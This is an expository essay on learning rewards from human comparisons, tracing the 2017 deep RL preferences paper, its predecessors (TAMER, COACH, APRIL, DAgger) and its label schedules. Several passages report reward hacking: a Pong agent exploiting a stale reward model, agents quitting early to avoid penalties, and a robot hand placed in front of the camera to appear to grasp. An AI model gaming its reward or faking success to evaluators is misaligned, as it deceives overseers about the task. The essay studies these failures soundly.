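# Online Reward Learning from Comparisons of the Current Policy's Behaviour: the 2017 Deep RL Work and What Followed

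## Learning a reward from comparisons: the terms used here

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that, in some runs, learned to play the video game Pong by keeping the ball in play more or less forever, without losing points or scoring any. A second neural network had inferred the program's reward from comparisons between short clips of play, and all the comparisons came from the beginning of training.

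OpenAI and DeepMind collaborated on the paper. Later authors often cite it as a founding work of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods that replace a hand-written measure of success with human judgements. Why the timing of the comparisons could matter depends on what the Pong program was maximising and where that quantity came from.

### Agents, rewards and goals that are hard to write down

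In reinforcement learning, an agent (here a computer program) acts in an environment one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation, such as the screen of a game, chooses an action and gets back a number called the reward. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, and in modern systems it is a neural network. A learning algorithm adjusts the network by trial and error to increase the total reward. The reward is the agent's only information about what the task is. If the reward in Pong is the change in the score, for example, an agent that earns more reward is playing better.

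Most tasks have no score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post that accompanied the paper, gives a backflip by a simulated robot as its example. Anyone can see whether the robot has done one. Writing a formula for it took the researchers two hours, and the result multiplied backward rotation by a factor with small bonuses for height, backward sliding and the work of the joints. The robot did flip, but the researchers thought it "a lot less elegant" than a version that learned from about 900 human comparisons, which took less than an hour to give. (That is the researchers' own eye, not a measurement, and they had supplied the comparisons too.)

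Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, is behaviour that scores high on the reward the agent receives but low on what its designers wanted. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards, and others that accumulate intermediate rewards and never reach the goal.

People could instead demonstrate the task, but few can demonstrate how to move a body that has many joints and doesn't resemble their own. They could also score each clip, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. One weakness of comparisons is that a person can only reward what looks right. OpenAI reported a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be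 grasping it.

### From choices to a reward

A clip ("trajectory segment" in the 2017 paper) is a short stretch of an agent's observations and actions. A person watches two clips and picks the better one. The reward model ("reward predictor" in the 2017 paper) is a neural network that assigns a reward to each step so that the clips' totals agree with people's choices. Its output then serves as the agent's reward.

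The link between totals and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the reward that the model gives to observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

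Suppose the rewards in clip 1 add up to 2 and those in clip 2 add up to 1. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or about 0.73. This probability depends only on the difference between the totals, so totals of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, and equal totals give 0.5. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

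To fit the model, an optimiser adjusts the network so as to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the database $D$ of answered comparisons:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{D} \big[\, m\log p + (1-m)\log(1-p) \,\big]$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1, and $m$ is the person's actual answer, which is 1 for clip 1, 0 for clip 2 and 0.5 for a tie. In the example, a person who picks clip 1 adds 0.31 to the loss, and one who picks clip 2 adds 1.31. Answers that contradict the model's prediction also change the network most, because the gradient with respect to the gap in totals is the predicted probability minus the actual answer. Its size is 0.27 for the expected choice and 0.73 for the surprising one.

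People also sometimes press the wrong button, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that an answer was random. This lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps predictions at 0.95. Without some such allowance, one mistaken answer on an easy comparison could produce a very large loss.

The person judges each clip as a whole and doesn't mark which moment led to the preference, so the network has to learn rewards for single steps whose sums fit the preferences across many different clips. Whether it learns the right rewards depends on which clips are in the database.

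### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the zero point of the reward. If 5 is added to the reward of every step and both clips last ten steps, both totals rise by 50, so the gap between them and the predicted preference stay the same. This is harmless while every episode lasts equally long, but where an agent can end an episode early, a constant bonus per step gives it an incentive to prolong the episode. In language models, both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so, as *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) notes, even adding a different constant for each prompt changes no predicted preference.

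The scale of the rewards affects the predicted choices. Doubling all rewards turns totals of 2 and 1 into 4 and 2, and raises the predicted probability of choosing the better clip from 0.73 to 0.88. How often people choose the worse clip therefore gives information about the size of their preference. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that choices can determine the reward of every possible step, including the zero point and scale. This requires that people's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and that there are unlimited comparisons between clips of any length, including single steps against empty clips.

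That result depends heavily on the errors, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Answers without errors reveal only an order, and any positive rescaling of the reward is equally consistent with that order. A synthetic oracle, a program that answers comparisons from the task's true reward in place of a person, gives answers of this kind. When the formula is fitted to them, the fit improves slightly with every increase in scale, so the final scale depends on how strongly the training procedure discourages large values. Real people fall somewhere between the two cases, and there is no reason to expect their mistakes to follow the formula exactly. Christiano and colleagues called the position of their reward "underdetermined" and its scale "arbitrary". They normalised it to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before the agent received it, mainly so that the usual settings of the learning algorithm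 would still work.

### A learning policy changes what its reward model has to score

The theorem also assumes comparisons of every possible clip, which is the assumption that matters for Pong. A real database holds only clips that some policy produced. An untrained Pong policy moves its paddle at random and misses most balls, so its clips show many lost points and hardly any long rallies.

The occupancy distribution of a policy is how often that policy visits each situation. Write $d_\pi(s)$ for the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends in situation $s$. With the zero point and scale settled, the average error of the reward model under that policy is

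$$\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,|\hat r(s) - r(s)|$$

where $r$ is the true reward. Some invented numbers show what happens when the policy improves. Let the model be off by 0.1 in ordinary play and by 2 in long rallies. An early policy that spends 1% of its time in long rallies meets an average error of about 0.12. A later policy that spends 60% of its time there meets an average error of 1.24, ten times as much, though nobody has touched the reward model. This is distribution shift: a difference between the data a model learned from and the data on which people now use it.

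Here the training process itself causes the shift, whereas in ordinary machine learning it comes from outside, as when a medical classifier is used at a new hospital. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highly. The policy tends to avoid situations whose reward the model underestimates, so those errors do little harm, but it seeks out and stays in situations whose reward the model overestimates. An agent that trains for long enough against a fixed reward model is in effect searching for that model's overestimates. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) attributes the Pong rallies to this problem. Once the feedback stopped, the reward model had to estimate rewards for situations on which it had received no feedback, and its estimates could be too high.

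Failure is not certain, because a network may generalise correctly to situations it has not met, and a policy may improve while staying in familiar situations. Experiments are needed to show how often either happens. The same concern has been raised about language models as well as video games. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) write in *Direct Nash Optimization* that reward functions can quickly become "stale" as the policy's output shifts in training.

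The obvious remedy is to ask people about the new behaviour and refit the reward model. This requires more labels, and it also means that the reward changes while the agent is learning from it. Kaufmann and colleagues list this changing reward among the difficulties specific to RLHF.

### Three things that go by the name "online"

Papers on language models often call this remedy online RLHF, but they also use "online" for two other arrangements that collect no new human feedback.

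One of these renews only the samples. The current policy produces fresh answers, and a frozen reward model, which is no longer updated, scores them. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) use "online" this way in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Their online method trains on answers from the current policy and their offline method on answers from a fixed dataset, but the online method's reward model learned from that same dataset. "Online DPO", as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, works similarly. (DPO, direct preference optimisation, trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, and in its original form uses no reward model.) The policy writes several answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the highest and lowest become the next training pair. The motive is mostly cost. *Multi-Objective Reward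 and Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that reward models typically learn offline and then supply rewards in the "online" phase because keeping human raters in the loop is expensive.

The Pong agent that rallied forever was online in this sense, because it kept generating new play, although the reward model scoring that play received no new comparisons. So even a solid result showing that fresh samples work better than old ones is not evidence about whether fresh human judgements help.

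Other work also renews the labels but gets them from another model. Rosset and colleagues sampled new answers from the policy during training and had GPT-4 choose between them. They then trained the policy directly on those choices, so there was no separate reward model to become outdated. GPT-4 is presumably much harder to exploit than a small network fitted to a few thousand clips, but it does not change during training, and no person checks its judgements of new behaviour.

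Unlike either of these, the 2017 method had people compare clips from the policy in training and used their answers to retrain the reward model while the policy went on learning. This meaning of "online" is also still in use. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) defines iterative online RLHF as a cycle in which human evaluators label pairs from the latest policy and the reward model then trains on the enlarged dataset. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a baseline called "Online-RLHF" that adapts the 2017 procedure, with up to 200 new runs of the current policy as candidates for comparison at each iteration.

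Some experiments are borderline cases. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) continually update a reward model on choices between the current policy's answers, as in 2017, but a larger reward model trained on real human feedback simulates the person making the choices.

### When the comparisons arrive

In offline collection, researchers gather all comparisons before the policy trains, or at the very start, and none afterwards. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) offers a clear test for offline collection, which is that the fitted model has no influence on the data. In online collection, researchers gather comparisons and retrain the reward model while the policy is learning, so the current reward affects the policy's later behaviour and therefore which comparisons people make next. The remaining difference among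 online methods is how often they retrain the reward model.

Batched collection falls between offline and online collection. It alternates rounds of labelling with rounds of policy training, and the reward model stays fixed within each round. Asghari and colleagues ran all three methods on the same language model, using batches of 64 prompts with one choice between two answers to each prompt. The offline version gathered every batch from the starting model, fitted a reward model and then trained the policy. The batched version, which they call periodic, stopped after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, to fit a new reward model to everything collected so far. It then trained a new policy from the original starting point and used that policy to write the next answers. The online version adjusted both networks a little after each batch.

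An on-policy comparison is a comparison between behaviours of the current policy, or of one very close to it. Even with online collection, not all comparisons in the database are on-policy, because older ones usually stay there after the policy has changed. Batched collection adds a delay. The first comparisons in a round are of the current policy's behaviour, but the reward model trained on them must serve for the whole of the next training phase, while the policy moves away from the behaviour people compared. Shorter rounds limit this drift but require more training runs, and Asghari and colleagues describe retraining from scratch at short intervals as computationally "onerous".

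## Before 2017: asking people about a learner's own behaviour

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that people had been judging the current behaviour of learning programs for years before the 2017 paper. They list ten earlier works on learning from human ratings or rankings, and say their algorithm takes the same basic approach as two papers by Riad Akrour and co-workers. They claim as their key contribution scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which trains multi-layer neural networks. How much else was new depends on what the earlier researchers asked people and how they used the answers.

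### Key presses while the agent plays

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) tested a system called TAMER on two small games. A person watches the agent act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. Each press refers to what the agent has just done, so the person always judges the current policy's behaviour. TAMER fits a linear model to predict how much approval each action will earn in each situation, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction. The agent doesn't plan ahead, because Knox and Stone assumed that a trainer has already considered an action's long-term effects before pressing a key.

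One of the games was Tetris, where the agent placed less than one piece per second and trainers could easily judge each placement. The other was Mountain Car, in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough momentum to reach the top. Its agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to judge single actions, so the program spread the feedback from each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

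Nine people trained Tetris agents, which cleared about 66 lines per game on average by the third game. The other methods in Knox and Stone's comparison table cleared five lines or fewer at that point, although one cleared more than 580,000 after 3,000 games. Human feedback therefore sped up early learning, but on a task for which a score was already available.

Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that a trainer's approval is a "moving target" because people expect more of an agent as it improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), a few months before the preferences paper. They asked online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells, rating every step on a slider from −50 to 50. The dog's moves were actually scripted, and on its third and last walk every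 dog took the same safe but slow route. Participants whose dog had previously walked straight through the forbidden cells rated the first step of this route +9.8 on average. The average was −18.3 among those whose dog had already taken the slow route twice, and −10.8 among those whose dog had taken the best route. Ratings varied a lot within each group, but the first group differed clearly from the other two.

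This gives ratings a way of going out of date that has nothing to do with new situations. The step and the task are the same, and the rating still changes sign because the learner has changed. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and follows its policy $\pi$ afterwards, and $V^\pi(s)$ is what it can expect from following $\pi$ throughout. If three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3, the middle action has an advantage of +1 while the agent always takes the worst action, and −1 once it always takes the best.

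Their algorithm, COACH, has no reward model. Approval directly raises the probability of the agent's recent actions and disapproval lowers it. One of the researchers used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. The robot saw through a camera, but the researchers had built the image features by hand. TAMER learned three of the five. It also forgot things: after many quick rewards had taught the robot to stay still near the ball, a single further reward for staying still made it drive off, because the one reward was smaller than the total the model had come to expect. (COACH has its own weaknesses. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that it can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is the advantage itself.)

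Comparisons should suffer less than ratings from rising standards, since a person judges both clips by the same standard at the same moment. This is an inference, as MacGlashan and colleagues studied only ratings. Christiano and colleagues raised the more practical objection that a COACH agent learns only while the trainer is giving feedback. Atari games take thousands of hours of play to learn.

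### One round of Akrour's loop

Akrour's group came to the problem from swarm robotics, where what matters is how the whole swarm behaves. An expert therefore cannot write down a reward for a single robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can often tell which of two attempts was better. The group published its first method in 2011. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) kept that method's loop and changed only how the program picks the next policy.

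The program first needs a description of behaviour. It clusters the robot's raw sensor and motor readings into recurring situations and describes each run by the share of time the robot spent in each of them. Say there are three, which an observer might call facing a wall, turning and crossing open floor, and that the best run so far is $(0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. (The numbers here are invented.)

A round begins when the robot runs a new policy in front of the expert. This run comes out as $(0.3, 0.3, 0.4)$. The expert gives a single bit of information, whether the run was better than the best so far, and here the answer is yes. The program adds the answer to an archive of all earlier ones.

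It then refits a utility, $J(\mathbf u) = \langle \mathbf w, \mathbf u\rangle$, which is a weighted sum of the shares of time. The weights $\mathbf w$ are the solution to

$$\min_{\mathbf w,\,\xi}\ \tfrac12\|\mathbf w\|^2 + C\sum_i \xi_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle \mathbf w, \mathbf u_i^{\text{better}}\rangle - \langle \mathbf w, \mathbf u_i^{\text{worse}}\rangle \ge 1-\xi_i,\quad \xi_i \ge 0$$

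The program finds the smallest weights that score the better run of every pair at least one unit above the worse run. Because experts make mistakes, the terms $\xi_i$ allow exceptions, with a penalty set by $C$. With only this one answer in the archive, the solution is $\mathbf w = (-1.67, 0, 1.67)$. Time spent facing a wall lowers a run's score, and time on open floor raises it. Turning has zero weight because both runs contained the same amount of it.

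The last step is to choose the next policy, and simply maximising the fitted utility would be a poor way to do it. A situation that appears in no earlier run has a weight of zero, so the robot would have no reason to seek it out. The 2011 method added a bonus for being different from earlier runs. APRIL instead works through both answers the expert might give about a candidate policy. It fits one set of weights, $\mathbf w^+$, as if the expert had preferred the candidate's run $\mathbf u_x$, and another, $\mathbf w^-$, as if the expert had preferred the best run so far, $\mathbf u_t$. Let $J^+$ and $J^-$ be the utilities with these two sets of weights, and $F^+$ and $F^-$ the minima reached in the two fitting problems. The candidate's score is the average over its possible runs of

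$$\frac{J^+(\mathbf u_x)}{F^+} + \frac{J^-(\mathbf u_t)}{F^-}$$

An answer that would be hard to reconcile with the earlier ones has a large minimum, so it gets less weight. If a candidate would spend half its time in a situation nobody has seen yet, $\mathbf w^+$ can give that situation a positive weight, so the candidate has a chance of being chosen. The robot runs the candidate with the highest score, and the next round begins.

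Only half of each comparison here is on-policy, since one run comes from the newest policy and the other from whichever earlier policy did best. The fitted utility still stays nearly up to date with the policy, because the expert answers one question for every change of policy, so the policy never goes through thousands of updates guided by the utility alone.

Akrour and colleagues tried APRIL on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy sets a drug dose each month for a year. The policies were neural networks with a single hidden layer, with 37 and 397 adjustable numbers. After about 15 comparisons, APRIL did as well as inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with much more information because it infers a reward from an expert's demonstration. However, a program made all the comparisons, using the car's position or the patient's final tumour size and drug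 toxicity. The experiments show that a few dozen correct answers can be enough for a small problem, but they don't show how well the method handles inconsistent answers from people.

### What the 2017 paper took from each

Christiano and colleagues say they follow the approach of APRIL and a 2014 successor by Akrour and three colleagues. They describe both as dealing with continuous tasks of four degrees of freedom or small discrete tasks, where the reward could be linear in "hand-coded features". That description doesn't quite fit APRIL, whose features came from clustering, but its reward was linear and its tasks were small. In both earlier papers, the expert judged whole runs. Akrour and colleagues had noticed that an expert might dislike a run because of one fragment of it, and suggested learning preferences over fragments as future work.

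Christiano and colleagues credit their way of asking people to a 2012 paper by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, which used comparisons between trajectories very similar to the 2017 clips. By their account, Wilson's group took the reward to be closeness to an unknown target policy, which was a linear function of hand-coded features, and estimated that policy by Bayesian inference. The most probable target policy then produced the behaviour directly, without reinforcement learning. The method needed to be able to reset the system to any chosen state, whereas the 2017 work compared clips that generally start from different states. The answers were synthetic, drawn from the same Bayesian model that the method assumed, and Christiano and colleagues doubted that the method would work with real people or on complex tasks. They don't say which policy produced the behaviour that Wilson's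 group compared.

Christian Daniel and colleagues' *Active Reward Learning* (2014) supplied the rule of asking questions where the reward estimate is most uncertain. Christiano and colleagues used a crude version of this rule and found that on some tasks it did worse than picking clips at random.

Several of the ingredients therefore existed by 2014: judgements of a learner's own behaviour, a reward fitted to comparisons, and refitting after each answer. The main reason the papers give for asking about new behaviour is to reduce the number of questions. Akrour and colleagues wanted to reach a good policy with as few as possible, and a run of the latest candidate was the most useful thing to ask about. Work in another field dealt most fully with the worry that a policy might behave in ways the data didn't cover.

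### The same trouble in imitation learning

Imitation learning trains a policy to copy a teacher. The simplest form, often called behavioural cloning, records which action the teacher takes in each situation and fits a policy to the record. Suppose this policy makes a mistake with probability $\epsilon$ in situations the teacher visits. A mistake may take it somewhere the teacher never went, where it hasn't learned how to get back, and every later action may be wrong too. Over $T$ steps there are $T$ chances of a first mistake, each with probability $\epsilon$, and each can make up to $T$ actions wrong.

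Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, start from this result. With $J$ the total cost of a run, at most 1 per step, and $\pi^*$ the teacher's policy, a clone is guaranteed only

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

and there are problems on which the extra cost really does grow with the square of $T$. If the policy instead has error $\epsilon$ in the situations that it visits itself, the guarantee becomes

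$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of a run if the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Take 100 steps and one mistake per thousand. The first bound allows an extra cost of 10, and the second, with $u = 3$, allows 0.3. Doubling the length of the run raises these to 40 and 0.6. The improvement depends on $u$ being small, which it is when a good driver could soon recover from the mistake. If one wrong move ruins the rest of the run, $u$ grows with $T$ and the second bound is no better than the first.

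To make few errors in the situations it reaches, a learner needs labels from those situations. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the algorithm of Ross and colleagues, collects them. The teacher first performs the task, and the program fits a policy to that demonstration. The policy then performs the task itself, while the teacher states what the right action would have been in each situation it reaches. The program adds these answers to the earlier data, fits a new policy to all of it and repeats. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $uT$, and the final error depends on how well the best single policy of the chosen kind can fit all the collected answers. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, a condition that suitably penalised linear models meet and neural networks generally do not.

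Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere. A human expert supplied the steering. Extra laps of expert driving did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were all much alike and never showed how to recover from a mistake. DAgger used the same number of laps, one per round, and after 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the teacher was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The cloned policy often got stuck right in front of an obstacle, because the teacher always jumped from further away and so never showed how to get out of that position.

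This closely resembles the case of the Pong agent. In both, the early data come from one distribution of situations and the trained policy ends up in another, so the method goes back to the teacher with the learner's current behaviour. Both methods also keep the old answers and refit to old and new answers together.

In DAgger, though, a person or program able to perform the task must supply the correct action in every situation the learner visits, and the learner trains its policy on those actions. With on-policy comparisons, a person only has to judge which clip is better, and may be unable to control the robot at all. The program trains a reward model on these judgments, then uses the reward model to train the policy.

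The extra step changes how the learner fails. A clone drifts from the teacher's behaviour by accident, but maximising a learned reward pushes a policy towards behaviour whose reward the model overestimates. The bounds of Ross and colleagues cover only accidental drift, so they can't be used to work out how many new comparisons a reward model needs.

There is no documented evidence that DAgger influenced the 2017 method either. Christiano and colleagues cite other work on imitation learning, but not DAgger. They may have known of it, and there is a real parallel between the methods, but they credit the preference-learning papers.

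### Learned rewards and scarce oversight in 2016

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, two of the 2017 authors, had also co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set out research problems about accidents in machine learning. Amodei and colleagues warn that an agent may be able to exploit a learned reward over a large space of inputs if the reward is far too high in even one direction. They observe that the reward function is usually fixed and cannot respond when a potentially powerful agent tries to game it. One remedy they suggest is a second agent that searches for behaviour the system rates highly but a human rates poorly.

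They also discuss the opposite remedy, which is to train a reward function ahead of time and then keep it fixed. If a reward keeps depending on what people say, an agent may find ways of influencing them, and a fixed reward removes that opportunity. But the reward function then can't learn anything more after pretraining, which they say "may create other vulnerabilities". They don't say which ones, and the paper contains no experiment on the question.

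"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" treats scarce human attention as a separate problem. A designer might want to reward what a user would think after studying the result for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training example. Amodei and colleagues proposed studying agents that see their reward on only a small fraction of steps, perhaps ones they choose themselves, but must still do well on all steps. One approach they list is to train a model to predict the missing rewards. As a toy example, they suggest learning Atari games from a small number of direct reward signals. Replacing those signals with comparisons gives something close to the 2017 design. The influence is documented, since the 2017 paper cites "Concrete Problems" where it describes what went wrong when all the comparisons were collected at the start of training.

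### Linear rewards, and learning that stopped with the feedback

TAMER, APRIL and Wilson's method all used linear models. More flexible models of preference existed. Akrour and colleagues mention a nonlinear one that helped users choose settings for computer graphics, and Christiano and colleagues cite work from 2016 that scaled inverse reinforcement learning to deep networks. Neither learned from people's judgements of an agent's own behaviour. Deep versions of the key-press methods came later. *Deep TAMER*, by Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, appeared in September 2017, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* extended COACH in 2019.

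The type of model affects how misleading a learned reward can be. APRIL's utility assigns zero weight to situations that no run has visited, which is uninformative but safe. A neural network can assign such situations any value, including a very high one.

Agents were known to exploit human feedback even without a network. MacGlashan and colleagues point to earlier research in which agents treated ratings as a reward to accumulate and fell into "positive reward cycles". For example, a dog that earns more for each step towards the goal than it loses for each step back does best by pacing to and fro. This can happen while the trainer is still watching, because of how the praise adds up, so it is a different fault from a reward model that has fallen behind the policy.

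To see that second fault, researchers would have had to stop asking questions while the agent went on learning, which they had little occasion to do with the earlier systems. In COACH, the policy doesn't change without feedback. In APRIL, each new policy brings a new question. Most of Knox and Stone's Tetris trainers did stop pressing keys by the end of the fifth game, but the agents then played on, mostly with a policy that no longer changed. Ross and colleagues came closest to a controlled test when they compared a fixed source of labels with a renewed one in a racing game, but those labels were steering commands. Nobody in this line of work had yet trained a deep network to maximise a learned reward for millions of steps after the last human answer.

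## The 2017 method: comparing clips from the policy in training

In Akrour's method, the expert answered one question for every new policy. Deep reinforcement learning produces new policies too quickly for this, because the algorithm adjusts the policy after every few dozen steps of play and an Atari game takes tens of millions of steps to learn. Christiano and colleagues used the reward model to score every step, so the policy could keep learning between answers.

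### Three processes side by side

The system consists of two networks, the policy and the reward model, and three processes that run at the same time.

One process runs the policy and trains it. In the Atari experiments, this process uses 16 copies of the game. After five steps in each copy, the reward model scores all 80 steps, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to earn more of this predicted reward, without using the game's own score.

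Another process cuts one- to two-second clips from the policy's play and shows them to a person in pairs. The person can pick either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". Picks and ties go into the database, and the program discards pairs the person couldn't judge.

The remaining process fits the reward model to the answers using the cross-entropy loss on the Bradley-Terry formula. The updated reward model then scores the next steps of play.

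The processes run asynchronously, so the policy keeps changing while a person compares two clips. An Atari run of 50 million steps took about a day, or around 580 steps a second. If a person takes four seconds to judge a pair, only about 29 of the run's 625,000 policy updates happen before the answer arrives. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues also specify that the candidate clips come "from the latest agent-environment interactions". A comparison is therefore close to on-policy when someone makes it.

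The start of a run is different because an untrained reward model gives arbitrary rewards. The first comparisons are between clips from a randomly initialised policy. In Atari, the reward model then trains for 200 epochs (passes through the data) before the policy learns anything. Christiano and colleagues did this to reduce the chance that the policy would "irreversibly" learn something bad from an untrained reward model. *rl-teacher*, an open-source implementation of the method, similarly records random behaviour, waits for a person to label the first batch (175 pairs in its example), and trains the reward model to convergence before the agent starts learning. According to OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback*, the whole system without the agents is under 1,000 lines of Python.

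The researchers also had to remove clues about the task from the environments. They covered the score in Atari games with a black background and blanked out the speedometer in the driving game *Enduro*. Many environments end an episode when the agent dies or falls over, which can teach the agent that falling is bad without any human feedback. So they hid the ends of Atari episodes from the agent, and in the robot tasks they replaced early endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about. This also made the reward's undetermined zero point harmless, since the agent couldn't cut an episode short.

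### Learning from a reward that keeps changing

Ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms assume that the reward for a given action in a given situation stays the same. Here it changes whenever the reward model does. Christiano and colleagues therefore used policy-gradient methods, which raise the probability of actions that led to more reward than expected. They chose A2C for Atari and TRPO for the simulated robots, reasoning that such methods work well with a changing reward and had already succeeded in imitation learning, where the reward also changes. It probably helps that these methods learn from recent experience and then discard it, so few of the rewards they use come from an old version of the reward model.

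The choice was a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used a value-based agent, which learns how much future reward to expect from each action and reuses a large store of old experience. Such a store would normally include old rewards, but theirs held only observations and actions, and the reward model computed the reward when the agent needed it. They judged the two kinds of agent comparably successful, although scores on individual games differed considerably.

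A changing reward also makes it risky for the policy to settle on one behaviour early. TRPO normally keeps the policy exploring by limiting how far it can move in one update. But suppose an early reward model happens to favour standing still. The policy may become so sure of standing still that it hardly tries anything else, which leaves a better reward model with no other behaviour to reward. Because the clips come from the policy, the rater would also mostly be comparing clips of a robot standing still. Christiano and colleagues therefore added an entropy bonus, a small extra reward for keeping the choice of action random. They set it to 0.01 on all the robot tasks except the swimming robot, where it was 0.001. This was the only setting of the learning algorithms that they say they adjusted. The Atari agents kept the usual bonus, also 0.01.

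Normalising the reward also matters more when the reward keeps changing. Without it, a refit that doubled all the rewards would affect the policy's learning like a doubling of its update size. The program holds the rewards' standard deviation at 1 for the robots and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues reset it every 100,000 steps and said its value was important for stable training.

*Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, a programmer's account of rebuilding the system as a side project, shows how easily this goes wrong. Training failed for a couple of months because of mistakes in normalising rewards and pixel values, even though the reward model predicted choices well throughout. Later, correcting an error in how the reward model used dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) stopped the agent from learning, again with no visible change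 in the accuracy of the predictions. A reward model can evidently predict well which clip people prefer and still be useless for training an agent.

### Making 5,500 labels last for 50 million steps

Someone who has 5,500 labels to spend on an Atari game could ask for most of them early, when the reward model knows least, or save them for later, when the policy reaches situations nobody has judged yet. Christiano and colleagues compromised. They took 500 labels from the random policy and then asked at a rate that fell roughly in proportion to

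$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

where $T$ is how long the agent has trained. The rate halves by the time $T$ reaches 5 million and falls to a third by 10 million. If it changes smoothly and the other 5,000 labels last exactly to the end, the number of labels after $T$ million steps is

$$N(T) = 500 + 5000\,\frac{\ln(1 + T/5)}{\ln 11}$$

Half of the later labels have been used by about 11.6 million steps, when $1 + T/5 = \sqrt{11}$, and the other half are spread over the remaining 38 million.

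This arithmetic is idealised, because the real schedule lowered the rate in steps and the contractors labelled at uneven speeds. The paper also gives $T$ in frames but the length of a run in timesteps, and each timestep covers four game frames. If $T$ means game frames, half of the later labels are collected even sooner, within about the first 6.8 million timesteps.

The reward model also trains only on recent labels, looping continuously over a buffer of the last 3,000. Christiano and colleagues explain that new labels may represent a shift in distribution and would have too little influence among many old ones. At the speed they report, one label for every ten steps of play, a full loop takes about 30,000 steps, so the reward model trains on a new label quickly. Old labels leave the buffer much more slowly. The table applies the formula above to a 24-hour run.

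| Steps played | Labels so far | Time between questions | Oldest labels in the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 4 seconds | from the random policy |
| 5 million | about 1,950 | 8 seconds | from the random policy |
| 11.6 million | 3,000 | 14 seconds | from the random policy |
| 25 million | about 4,240 | 25 seconds | from 2.1 million steps |
| 50 million | 5,500 | 46 seconds | from 8 million steps |

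The buffer first fills at 11.6 million steps, and the last labels from the random policy drop out at about 16 million. At the end of the run, half of the comparisons in the buffer are still from before 22 million steps. Some are tens of millions of steps old, so the reward model's data are only approximately on-policy.

Keeping only the newest labels would not obviously be better. The reward model would have very little to learn from late in training, and it might stop penalizing early mistakes such as missing the ball. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label they collected and still got good results. Neither paper compares different buffer sizes, so the figure of 3,000 looks like a reasonable guess.

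The robot tasks followed the same plan on a smaller scale. A quarter of the comparisons (175 out of 700) came from the untrained policy, and the rate of new comparisons then halved within the first 2 million frames.

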